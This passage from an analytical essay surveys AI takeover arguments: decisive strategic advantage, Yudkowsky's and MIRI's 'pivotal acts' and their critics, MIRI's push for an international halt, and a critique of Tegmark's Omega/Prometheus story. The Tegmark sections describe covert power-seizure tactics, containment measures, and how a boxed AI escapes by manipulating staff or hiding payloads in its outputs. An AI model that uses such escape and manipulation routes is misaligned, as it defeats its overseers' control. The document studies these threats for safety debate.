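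Another reader, Diego Caleiro, thought the threshold was too high. A project might need to overpower only the armies of the northern hemisphere, not half the world economy. It could also end up with most of the world's wealth without producing it, by stealing faster than the world economy grew. It might impersonate companies online, or behave like the Italian mafia, which mixes legitimate business with theft and weakens the police from within.

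Christiano answered that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. He thought AI looked more suited to production than to war, which also requires soldiers and equipment. An economically dominant firm was therefore more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with robbing everyone else. He took most seriously the possibility of a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research capacity went from a small part of the economy's value to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. But the change would have to surprise other investors, who would otherwise bid up the price beforehand.

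Christiano and Bostrom disagreed less than this exchange may suggest. Christiano agreed that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. If capability doubled about once a week, a front-runner with a 13-week lead would have a 10,000-fold gap. In Bostrom's example with falling recalcitrance, the 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold gains come less than a day apart. Whether a 10,000-fold gap is absurd or expected depends on how recalcitrance behaves near human level, which neither man could measure.

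Grace raises a separate difficulty for Bostrom by pointing out that an AI sold to many users is not one strategic actor. She expected the choice between selling an AI and hoarding it to be obvious to its owner when the time came. The inventor of writing could have seen it as a tool for rapid self-improvement, but probably should not have kept it to seize power alone.

This is a strong objection to the story in which the owners take over, because a company that sells its best system also gives its capabilities to everyone who might resist. It is weaker against an AI takeover, because if all the copies shared a hidden goal and could coordinate, they might act as one agent regardless of who was paying for them. Wide sales would then have placed that agent inside most of the world's institutions.

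### Bostrom's later views

Bostrom later also considered a decisive strategic advantage as a possible policy goal. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) warns that superintelligence could lead to a cheap "doomsday device" or to a race in which developers neglect safety. It suggests stronger international cooperation, but also raises the possibility of preferring paths that give some actor such an advantage. That actor could then stabilise the world if a catastrophic failure of coordination seemed likely, for example by taking central control of the dangerous technology.

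Five years later, Bostrom was more concerned with who would own the front-runner. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposed that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the host country. He imagined capping any one state's stake at perhaps 20 percent. He called the model "basically the status quo" and said he was offering it for comparison with other options, without very high conviction.

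The proposal could involve one company or several, and Bostrom didn't favor either version. Competition normally brings faster progress and cheaper products, but a single company with a large lead could stop at a critical point to test its safeguards, which is difficult with a less careful competitor close behind. Bostrom still took the possibility of a single winner seriously. He advised investors who feared that one company would become an immensely rich monopolist to buy shares in all the plausible contenders.

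His attitude to governments had changed more. In 2014 he had predicted nationalisation without objecting to it, and described the Manhattan Project as ultimately accountable to American voters. In 2025 he pointed out that only a handful of congressional leaders had known about the project, and that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. A nationalised American project would also exclude the 95.8 percent of humanity who live elsewhere. He therefore suggested ways to make seizure harder, such as treaties, data centres in several countries, and chips that run only while enough governments keep sending coded approval.

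Such protections work against a state that wants to take over a company, but they would do little against a company or an AI that already had a decisive strategic advantage. Shareholders' rights depend on courts and governments being able to enforce them. Bostrom intended the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence.

The following year, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, considering only their own interests. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause requires either a front-runner with time to spare or several developers who trust one another. He treated the launch of superintelligence as a single event in his calculations, but noted that it could instead arrive through "a more continuous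 and distributed process" of advances, deployments and integration into the economy. That is much closer to what Hanson had expected in 2008.

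## Pivotal acts: using the first powerful AI to stop the others

Suppose a careful company builds the first AI powerful enough to take over the world, and the AI is safe. A year later, a careless company builds another that isn't safe. The first company's care has only delayed the danger by a year, unless it used that year to stop the second company. In 2008, Yudkowsky already hoped that the first AI would protect people from later ones. In the 2010s, he used the term "pivotal act" for whatever the first project has to do with its head start.

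He later gave rough estimates of how soon other groups would catch up. In September 2021 he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that, at best, only a very few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. The next year he wrote that two years after the leading group became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so later groups could be smaller and poorer than the first.

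### A term that Yudkowsky did not want stretched

Yudkowsky wrote up the idea on Arbital, a website planned as a successor to Wikipedia. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as covering actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", which excludes almost everything that people normally call important. Yudkowsky gave the example of a fault that made robotic cars run down pedestrians in large numbers. Humanity would bury its dead and move on, he wrote, so even this would be too small to count as an existential catastrophe, his term for the bad counterpart of a pivotal act.

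Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term because he expected people to be tempted to stretch it. For example, a researcher who wants an AI safety grant could work on making a machine safe when it is smarter than its makers, which is hard and may lead nowhere. But the same researcher can be sure of finishing a paper on how robotic trucks affect jobs. To justify that paper, the researcher might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race for AI. Each link could be true, but so many other things affect growth and hostility that the paper would make almost no difference to the outcome. Yudkowsky called this a bait and switch, since the funder thinks it is paying to save the future but gets ordinary research.

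He also compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and most of the other cards are ordinary AI products. The dealing continues until an ace comes up or some other card stops it. A voice assistant is an ordinary card, so the dealing would continue even if, as people sometimes say, companies will build voice assistants because consumers want them more than general AI.

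A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 to 51 percent would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal". A card that slowed the dealing by 1 percent wouldn't count either. This cutoff is odd, because eighty cards that each added one percentage point would improve the deck as much as the single pivotal card, yet none of them would qualify. Yudkowsky ignored small improvements because people exaggerate them. That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that small improvements can't add up, as critics later emphasized.

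### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Yudkowsky's main worked example starts with an AI that its makers have prevented from modelling human minds in any detail. It can still do molecular engineering, and it understands an instruction to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed. It does this without simulating whole human brains to test the device. Its operators then scan fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

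At that speed, the researchers would get about 27 years of thinking time per day and almost two centuries per week. They would spend it on the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI that reliably does what its makers intend. They might fail, so this act would not save the world by itself. But without it, the fifty researchers would work at the same speed as everyone else and have no time to check their results. Yudkowsky counted it as pivotal because it would change what success depends on.

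In Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Total Nano Domination", a day's lead in nanotechnology is enough for one state to dominate the world. In this example, the project uses its lead to think, which it can do without outsiders noticing. However, the example assumes an AI that can work out how to copy a brain while knowing very little about minds, and it's not clear that this is possible.

The other candidates on Yudkowsky's list were enhancing human intelligence enough to produce people much smarter than anyone alive, preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, and developing nanotechnology that leads directly to one of the other acts. He hoped the prevention could be temporary and cause only acceptable damage.

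His list of events that don't qualify includes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. His two borderline cases were a gene therapy that raises everyone's IQ to at least 120 and a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies.

The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was an unusually direct test of one of these judgements. It did not make a dangerous AI any harder to build, so Yudkowsky was right to leave it off the list of pivotal acts. It also illustrates a problem he discussed with Ngo in 2021. He said that if aliens promised to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a proof of one hard theorem, there would be a plausible way to save the world, because people could try to build an AI that was very good at finding proofs and not much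 else. But nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would stop other projects.

### The least capable AI that could do enough

The idea's main practical use was in deciding what kind of AI to build. It's easy to build a completely safe AI that can't do anything pivotal. Yudkowsky's examples were Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. An AI that can do anything might save the world but is much harder to make safe. He therefore asked whether some pivotal act could be done by an AI that was much safer to build because it did only that one thing.

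MIRI (2017) built a strategy around this question, though it used different words. In a fundraising post that December, it started from a good future and worked backwards, asking at each stage what would most likely have come before:

1. Humanity works out what kind of long-run future it wants.
2. To do this without rushing, it needs a stable period in which nobody is about to destroy the world.
3. The period of acute risk must therefore end first.
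4. Ending it takes some new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have AGI carry out a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. The AGI should have the bare minimum of capabilities for those tasks, because each extra capability makes alignment harder.
7. A trustworthy project must be ahead in AGI, and must understand in detail how its system works.
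8. Leading researchers must therefore choose, early on, designs that people can understand and align.

MIRI later added a warning not to misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", because it wanted a highly aligned system with very little capability.

The project in the seventh step needed trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, tight security and a policy of keeping its research private. It also needed a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI thought AGI might come from anything between a small startup and a large multinational collaboration, but it didn't believe any existing project met all these conditions.

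Of the seven steps in the takeover story, this plan depends most on gap, concealment and conversion, and MIRI argued only for conversion. It gave no reason to expect a careful project to be ahead, even though careful work normally takes longer. Nor did it discuss how governments would react to the technology that ended the period of acute risk. The plan doesn't explicitly need acceleration, since the AGI has to do engineering rather than improve itself. The trustworthy leadership was supposed to take care of control, and MIRI wanted to avoid permanence.

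A limitation of working backwards is that the most plausible route it finds to a good outcome may still be unlikely. MIRI called this route its "mainline" success scenario, which is different from a forecast that events would follow it.

### How the meaning changed

LessWrong writer Raemon (2022) says in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that the Arbital page dates from 2015, but the term spread widely only after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon thought most people had picked up the term from context without reading the page.

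In the original version of the page, "pivotal" applied to disasters as well as successes. An AI taking over the universe and destroying everything of value counted as a pivotal event. This caused confusion, because the difficulty of a pivotal act depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts as one. By late 2021, researchers mostly used the word for good outcomes, and in November Yudkowsky agreed to a revision of the page. It now uses "existential catastrophe" for the bad events and "astronomically significant event" for both kinds.

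The Arbital project had shut down in 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains that the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong. The definition readers find today is therefore a 2015 idea in wording from 2021.

Raemon complained that people had begun to use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay could qualify if someone also had a plan for using the time, but that it would otherwise only postpone the problem. If the plan would succeed as long as humanity survived for six years after AGI, a six-year delay would be enough.

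### "Melt all GPUs"

In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky's standard example was an AI that melts all GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. He said he did not plan to do this, because it would have to work everywhere in a complicated world and so would be needlessly hard to do safely. He had another act in mind that he thought would be easier, but he preferred not to name it. He kept using the GPU example because it showed roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. It also showed how far any effective act, including his preferred one, would be from normal politics.

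Ngo suggested a gentler act, having the AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous, because an AI that solves alignment must be able to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, the same abilities it would need to escape or to manipulate its makers. He preferred an AI that did engineering and thought about people as little as possible.

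In 2022 he went further and argued that no safe, weak AI could perform a pivotal act. If a weak system were enough, people could probably do the job already. They can't, because other people oppose it and are about equally capable. The AI would therefore have to find ways of acting that humans could not, and a system able to do that could also kill everyone if it had the wrong goals.

The argument makes the 2017 strategy look much less attractive, because even the least capable AI that could perform a pivotal act would be extremely dangerous. Yudkowsky had lowered his standard for success accordingly, writing that he would accept an AGI that could carry out such an act with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

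Yudkowsky may have dismissed weaker systems too quickly. Some things are out of reach because people haven't agreed to do them, and a modest AI might help them agree by producing evidence or making inspections cheaper. He considered an AI that improves public debate but thought it would not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. Whether he was right depends on how fast governments could respond, which is a question about politics as much as about AI.

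### A brief advantage or lasting rule?

A pivotal act requires less than a singleton does. The project only needs a lead large enough to do one thing that its rivals can't prevent, and it only needs to keep that lead until the act is done. In the example of the fifty researchers, the project never has to give anyone an order. After the act, a project could in principle hand over its AI and disband.

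Nate Soares, who is now MIRI's president, has argued that a project in this position has a duty not to decide the future. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent. He thought locking in today's values would be the same mistake, so the project should make the world safe and then leave the larger questions to a process that allows for moral progress. He admitted that the situation was an enormous moral hazard, but he was optimistic because he believed that the alignment researchers he knew were trying not to impose their own views, and that anyone competent enough to succeed would probably see why they shouldn't.

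This is weak protection. Drexler refused to rely on a conqueror's self-restraint, and OpenAI's founders did not trust one another with this kind of power even though they all said they wanted to prevent a dictatorship.

Some pivotal acts may also be hard to keep brief. A reader of one of the 2022 discussions asked what the project would do after melting the chips, since every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild the factories. The reader argued that to make the act last, the project would need an AI that could defeat all the world's armies, and would probably have to take over the government as well. Another reader replied that an AI might use propaganda and avoid angering governments. The first reader thought this was just another way of becoming the world government.

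Pivotal acts that produce knowledge, such as running researchers at high speed, are clearly distinct from creating a singleton. The distinction is much less clear for acts that prevent other people from doing something, because someone has to keep preventing it. An agency that can stop every other power from building superintelligence for as long as it likes already has much of what Bostrom meant by a singleton.

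### Critch's objections

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised the idea in two posts in 2022. He was mainly concerned with what happens while a company is still planning the act.

A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force must hire people who are comfortable with this. Critch expected them to be suspicious of outsiders and, as the company grew, of each other. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Employees also change jobs, so competitors would learn of the plan. Those competitors would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would try harder to build a powerful AI first.

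In the terms of the 2013 race model, threatening to destroy a team's work would raise its enmity, which can make the teams much less careful. The planned act would have to be very likely to succeed to make up for the added risk.

Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continued, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first project must stop the others by itself. He argued that long before it had AGI, it would have surprising systems to show influential people who had doubted the danger, and that these people could help regulate the industry. He thought humanity should develop ways to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones to do it. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to be planning pivotal acts, though he had met at least a dozen people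 who seriously thought they should.

In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak AI could do the job alone. He took this as a reason not to want any single actor to try. Many institutions could instead bring about the same outcome in pieces, which he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system" that makes the internet much more secure and can physically shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

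Yudkowsky answered that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are. Another commenter asked what the system would do if the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia.

These questions reveal a gap in Critch's example, but they apply to any attempt to control AI worldwide, including Yudkowsky's. Critch argued that many institutions acting openly would cause less alarm than one company acting alone, and Yudkowsky doesn't address this in his reply.

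### If nobody else acts

Defenders of pivotal acts mostly agreed that collective action would be better. Soares wrote that a competent international collaboration would ideally manage the arrival of AGI, but that since none existed, the job would fall to whoever happened to be in a position to do it.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, made a similar case in the discussion under Critch's second post. He distinguished between an action that is unlikely to cause harm and one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests that might have been faulty. This reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more damage. Similarly, a project that refuses to perform a pivotal act avoids causing a disaster itself but may leave someone else able to cause one.

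Bensinger expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first one's arrival unless someone acted. He also thought that safety-conscious projects would already be slower than careless ones, so he was very reluctant to put extra obstacles in their way. He objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject because, if one turned out to be necessary, he would rather rely on people who had thought about it for decades than on people improvising at the last minute. He favoured a version of the fast researchers, in which thousands of copies would watch AI projects and intervene only where there was danger.

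Another commenter agreed that planning to act alone obviously causes problems, but thought Critch should have compared this with getting all the major governments to act together, which might be far harder. Critch replied that this ignored the harm that intending to carry out the act would do beforehand. The commenter answered that aiming for a single project's act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for how others would react. Neither had evidence that could settle the odds.

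The researcher Jan Kulveit doubted the whole framework. He gave planned pivotal acts only a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. As he understood the definition of a pivotal act, it excluded even a measure with an 80 percent chance of making another 20 percent of AI developers take safety seriously each year. Under Raemon's post, a commenter with similar views compared AI to a nuclear power plant. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the reactor, but power plants are normally safe because engineers add many layers of protection. Bensinger believed AGI was an exception to such general rules, and he thought the rules were no help in recognising exceptions.

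Much of this disagreement depends on takeoff speed. If AI goes from manageable to unstoppable within months, small improvements in safety don't have time to accumulate. If the change takes many years, as Critch's piecemeal process requires, a company that plans a sudden act is likely to frighten others unnecessarily.

### MIRI turns to an international halt

MIRI gave up on its 2017 plan in stages. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had started three years earlier had largely failed. After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI was surprised by how capable the new models were and by how seriously the public and politicians took its warnings. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time".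 Its new priorities were public communication and policy.

In 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed a worldwide halt to AI research as hopeless. In 2022 he still thought that restraint by the most powerful groups would only delay disaster, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely. But by then he had even less hope in the alternative. In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth.

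By then the campaign had largely replaced the old research. MIRI (2025) reported that it had two main teams, one for communications and one for governance, and supported only a small amount of alignment research. It spent about $7.1 million that year. Members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI acknowledged that it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

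MIRI's Technical Governance Team also drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed halting dangerous advances until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risks. Its two main parts limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of AI research. Together they address Yudkowsky's point that both chips and software would have to stop. The training limits are easier to enforce than they would have been in 2008, because training a leading model now takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Research is harder to police, and better algorithms gradually reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs.

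Like the 2017 plan, this one is meant to end the period of acute risk, but it no longer requires a front-runner, secrecy or a powerful AI. It depends instead on governments noticing the danger and using the power they already have, contrary to the assumption in most of the takeover stories that they will fail to do so. MIRI must also now answer the questions that Yudkowsky put to Critch, because somebody has to monitor the chips and decide what to do about a country that refuses.

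MIRI wants the halt to be temporary. When it changed course, both Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people at their present ability should not try to solve alignment at all. They wanted humanity to become smarter first, for example through brain emulation, and leave the problem to those smarter people. Enhanced human intelligence is one of the pivotal acts on the Arbital list, so on their view a treaty would allow time for another part of the old plan.

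In May 2026, MIRI (2026) still considered catastrophe the most likely result if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported an opinion article in *The Hill* that urged the United States government to lead a global halt. In October, MIRI updated a memo that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures in China to show that the country has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. Such statements make negotiations easier to imagine, but willingness to discuss AI governance does not imply willingness to stop building AI.

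## The Omega team in Life 3.0

MIRI's 2017 strategy called for a trustworthy project that kept its research private and had time to spare. A few months earlier, Tegmark (2017) had told a story in *Life 3.0* about a similar project, except that it uses its lead to take over the world. Tegmark teaches at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies. In chapter 4, he changes the story in several ways and points out problems with it.

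### From a Friday morning to a world government

The Omega team is a research group inside a company that earns its money from ordinary AI products. Colleagues elsewhere in the company are fond of the team but think it is decades away from building general AI. The team encourages this belief because it is actually very close. The chief executive picked its members for idealism as well as talent, and has warned them that governments would even kidnap people to stop the project or steal its code. They go ahead because they are convinced someone less idealistic will otherwise build general AI first.

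The Omega team's AI, Prometheus, is still far worse than people at many things, but the team has worked hard to make it good at programming AI systems. They accept Good's argument and expect it to improve itself until it can learn everything else. They tell their families they are on a company retreat and start Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday. The second version is ready by 10 a.m., the fifth by 2 p.m. and the tenth by nightfall.

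The tenth version earns the first money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs such as transcribing recordings. It can do about half the types of job offered there. Every dollar the team spends on rented computers returns more than two dollars about eight hours later, and the team reinvests the proceeds. By Sunday the team is making about $1 million a day, the most it can earn without attracting attention.

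On Sunday night the team watches Prometheus's first film, an animated comedy. The following Friday it opens a streaming site with three series. The first episode of each is free and the rest cost 49 cents. After a month the site takes in $10 million a day, after two months it has overtaken Netflix, and after three it takes in over $100 million a day.

The team then moves into research and manufacturing. It hires scientists and engineers in several places and gives them reports written by Prometheus, pretending that they come from researchers at the other sites. Within two years the team has the best computer hardware in the world, which it keeps for Prometheus. Meanwhile, apparently unrelated companies launch products including a battery that stores twice the energy in half the mass and a wire that superconducts at room temperature. Over the following years, robots replace most workers in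 industries from mining to retail. The companies hire many of the displaced workers for community projects and give generously to local politicians.

Within a year of the launch, the team also runs free news channels that carry no advertising and deliberately lose money. In a divided country, it gives each political camp its own channel and makes the channels appear to have different owners. About two years in, when viewers trust the channels, the team starts trying to change their minds. Its programmes make old enemies look more human and nuclear war more frightening. It also produces series of educational videos. Each video shifts the viewer's opinions a little and makes them want to watch the next.

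Support grows for a programme with seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Five of these directly weaken states. Of the other two, democracy gives the team's media more influence over who governs, and socially responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide. Parties with this programme win landslide victories in one country after another.

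The team's companies then set up a charity called the Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget eventually dwarfs that of all governments combined. It gradually takes on the role of a world government. A few dictators resist violently and fall to coups or uprisings. The planet now has a single ruling power, and the tale ends with the question of what that power plans to do.

### What the money can buy

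The story's early figures are consistent. Money that doubles every eight hours grows by 9 percent an hour and eightfold in a day. Six doublings fit between Friday night and Sunday night, so the team could reach a profit of $1 million a day from a starting stake of about $18,000. Tegmark acknowledges that the real limit is how much work Mechanical Turk has to offer.

Growth then slows a great deal. Revenue rises from $10 million to $100 million a day in two months, doubling about every 18 days. At 49 cents an episode, $100 million a day is about 200 million paid episodes. If revenue kept doubling at that pace, it would match the output of the entire world in less than seven months, but viewers have limited time and money to spend on cartoons. The team has to enter other industries, where engineers must build things and patients must take part in drug trials. This work takes time, so the story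 goes on for years after the initial ten-hour burst of self-improvement.

After three months the team takes in $100 million a day, about as much as one large media company. That is $36.5 billion a year, or less than 0.05 percent of world output, which was around $80 trillion at the time. Disney had more revenue and still could not overrule a government. Since the team doesn't want to use force, it needs to win elections.

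Tegmark offers what he calls a simple mathematical explanation for its popularity. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4 percent of the world's income, so the team's companies can win their votes with a modest share of the profits. But 4 percent of the world's income was about $3.2 trillion a year, nearly ninety times what the media company takes in. Raising the incomes of the poorest half by just a tenth would cost $320 billion a year. The team can afford this only after its disguised companies control a large part of the economy, which they can do only if governments leave them alone. The news channels and political donations therefore have to keep governments from interfering long before the team can afford to raise the incomes of billions of people.

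### How the team hides, and what it can't sell

Most of the people who work for the team don't know it. The team's Mechanical Turk accounts are in the names of thousands of people it invented months in advance. The streaming company claims to buy its films from small studios in places like Yakutsk in Siberia, where few journalists would go to check. The company's staff handle marketing and say that the production team is somewhere else. The company also hires real screenwriters as cover. It sticks to animation at first because lifelike characters would lead viewers to ask who the actors were.

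As the team grows, it builds its own data centres so that nobody can discover it through its spending on rented computers. The data centre staff believe they are running ordinary commercial facilities. Lawyers hide who owns the technology companies, which mostly stay off the stock market. Some people still suspect that an advanced AI is behind the films, and the team responds with a disinformation campaign that Tegmark describes as only "fairly successful".

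The team also protects itself from Prometheus, because it doesn't know how the system's goals will change as the system improves. The main system has no internet connection and can only send messages and documents to one computer that the team controls. Programs that Prometheus writes for use elsewhere run inside "Pandora's Box", a simulated computer with almost no features. A transcription program, for example, receives one sound file and returns one text file. The team's software then erases the memory and reinstalls the program, so it can't learn from one job to the next.

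These precautions rule out some of the most profitable markets. The team first wanted to sell computer games, and expected to turn $1 million into $250 million in about a week. But a game with elaborate graphics needs full access to the player's computer, so it can't run inside the box. A curious player might also reverse-engineer the code. The team's security specialist talks the others out of selling games, and the same reasoning excludes most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The team also refuses to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly. It chooses films because they are valuable, need no manufacturing and seem easy for people to understand.

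Confining Prometheus makes the secret harder to keep. It can't run a laboratory or buy advertising itself, so people must, and each of them might notice something odd. An AI with more freedom would need fewer human helpers, but the team would have less control over it.

### How chapter 4 changes the story

Tegmark first supposes that the chief executive has goals like Hitler's or Stalin's and hides them until he has enough power, or that power corrupts him later. Prometheus could read every message, listen to every call and understand them all. The government could make everyone wear a bracelet that reports what they do and say, and that can hurt or kill them. Human police sometimes refuse an order to massacre people, but an automated system would carry it out. Tegmark thinks such a state would be virtually impossible to overthrow. This is his main argument that a takeover could be permanent,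 a question the original tale leaves open.

A ruler who didn't care about public approval could skip the elections and have Prometheus design weapons that nobody else understood. This route would be faster and need less persuasion, and the team would have to stay hidden only until the weapons were ready.

In another version, armed federal agents raid the company, arrest the team and take the technology for the government. Tegmark says that hiding such a large project from state surveillance would be hard even with the technology of 2017, and that progress in AI may make it harder. The agents might also be impostors working for a foreign power or a competitor, but in either case the team would no longer decide how to use Prometheus.

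Tegmark then argues that Prometheus would very likely escape the team's control, even if it didn't hate its makers. He asks the reader to imagine that a disease has killed everyone over five except one adult, whom a group of small children has locked in a cell. The children want help rebuilding the world, but they veto anything that might let the adult out, including a lesson on growing food. Even an adult who wanted only the best for them would probably try to escape, because the children are so slow and make so many mistakes. Prometheus might see the team the same way.

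Tegmark finds several "glaring security flaws" in the team's precautions. Prometheus could manipulate a lonely employee, for example, or hide something harmful in its films, which soon become too numerous for anyone to check carefully. The films were supposed to be safe because people could understand them, but a viewer can follow the plot without detecting everything in the file. The team could require two people whenever anyone uses the system, but Tegmark thinks that a sufficiently persuasive AI might win over a whole group.

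Once free, Prometheus sells the games that the team was afraid to sell. It makes $250 million in the first week, and soon $10 billion. It hires people who believe they work for a normal company, although almost everyone they meet on video calls is a simulation. It also builds robots that the team would never have allowed. The takeover follows the same general plan as before, but much faster.

An escaped Prometheus would have a control problem of its own, because its parts would run on computers all over the world. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return. Tegmark calculates that to a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second, this delay would feel as long as four months feels to a person. Central approval of every decision would be too slow, so the local parts would need some independence, and Prometheus would have to make sure none of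 them revolted.

All these versions assume that Prometheus goes from below human level to far above it within days, and that one power ends up in charge. Like Bostrom, Tegmark thinks a fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely. The team made its fortune only because it had a monopoly. In a slow takeoff, rival companies would compete for the jobs on Mechanical Turk until the pay fell to almost nothing, and profits from films and inventions would fall in the same way.

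Tegmark also describes how high costs could delay an intelligence explosion. If the first AI able to do human-level work cost $1 million for each hour of that work, it would make headlines, but people would remain the cheaper way to improve it. It would make sense to let the AI take over that programming only when its cost fell well below a programmer's wage. Rivals and governments would have plenty of warning during the years of cost-cutting in between. Tegmark avoids this delay in the tale by giving the team a great deal of computing power and poor initial software, so that Prometheus can improve many times over just by rewriting its own code.

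### What Tegmark claims

Tegmark divides an AI takeover into three steps: building human-level AI, using it to create superintelligence, and using or releasing the superintelligence to take over the world. He considers the first step hard to rule out, and the second as well once the first has happened. For the third, he argues that humans dominate other animals by outsmarting them, so something smarter could do the same to humans.

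Tegmark tells readers to take his scenarios with a grain of salt, and he doesn't claim that the Omega team's story is likely. He says the scenarios mainly show how "clueless" everyone is about what will happen. He thinks people who can't convince themselves that a fast takeover is extremely unlikely should understand it well enough to take precautions. In a footnote, he explains that he set the story in the economy of his own day for simplicity, though most researchers thought human-level AI was at least decades away. He adds that the team's plan should become easier as people can order more services online with no questions asked.

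At the end of chapter 4, Tegmark concludes that a group in control of an intelligence explosion "may be able to take over the world in a matter of years", and that an uncontrolled AI might do so even faster. This claim is about what could follow an intelligence explosion, so it does little to show that one will happen or that only one group will have it. Many people probably read the tale without these qualifications. In 2017 the magazine Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man*, under the line "How AI might take over the world", without the criticisms from chapter 4.

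### What the reviewers objected to

Dan Falk, in Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017), recommended the book and noted that *Science* and *Nature* had also reviewed it favourably. Frank Rose, in *When Machines Run Amok* (2017), complained that Tegmark neither refuted nor championed most of his scenarios, which made the whole exercise seem "divorced from reality". Rose recognised that Tegmark wanted readers to decide what future they would like, but found this a little naive.

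Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, made the most detailed criticism of the story in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. He noted that no other team on Earth in the story comes remotely close to the Omegas. He thought the story assumes that a simple, general design for intelligence exists, and that one small team finds it and keeps it secret. He expected Tegmark to argue for these assumptions at length in a book of about 350 pages, but found little more than suspicions. Tegmark is right that a team that grows fast enough can stay ahead, but Hanson pointed out that this is little indication of how likely such growth is.

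Hanson also doubted that an AI could first become good at improving itself and then pick up everything else quickly. He argued that people mostly learn particular skills, and that students have trouble applying a lecture to a slightly different exam question a month later. He added that Prometheus learns its first paid jobs without vast amounts of hardware. This last point is doubtful, because Tegmark describes a large, custom-built computer cluster and relies on it in chapter 4 to explain the speed of the takeoff.

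Leonardo Impett, writing in New Left Review, called the tale "Asimov-esque" and said that Tegmark had no interest in the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence. He wrote that many AI researchers would question whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without being able to touch anything. The success of language models has since made Tegmark's choice of training material look quite good. Impett's complaint about engineering holds up better, because training a leading model takes far longer than a morning. He also criticised Tegmark for neglecting the role of AI in global capitalism. The tale includes many companies, but the one at its centre has no shareholders or creditors who ask where its money comes from.

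In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, the physicist Brian Keating (2018) compared the opening story of *Life 3.0* to a screenplay. He found the book persuasive on the whole, but asked what would happen if two AIs fought over scarce resources. This couldn't happen in the opening story, because Prometheus has no rival AI.

### Where the plan would probably break

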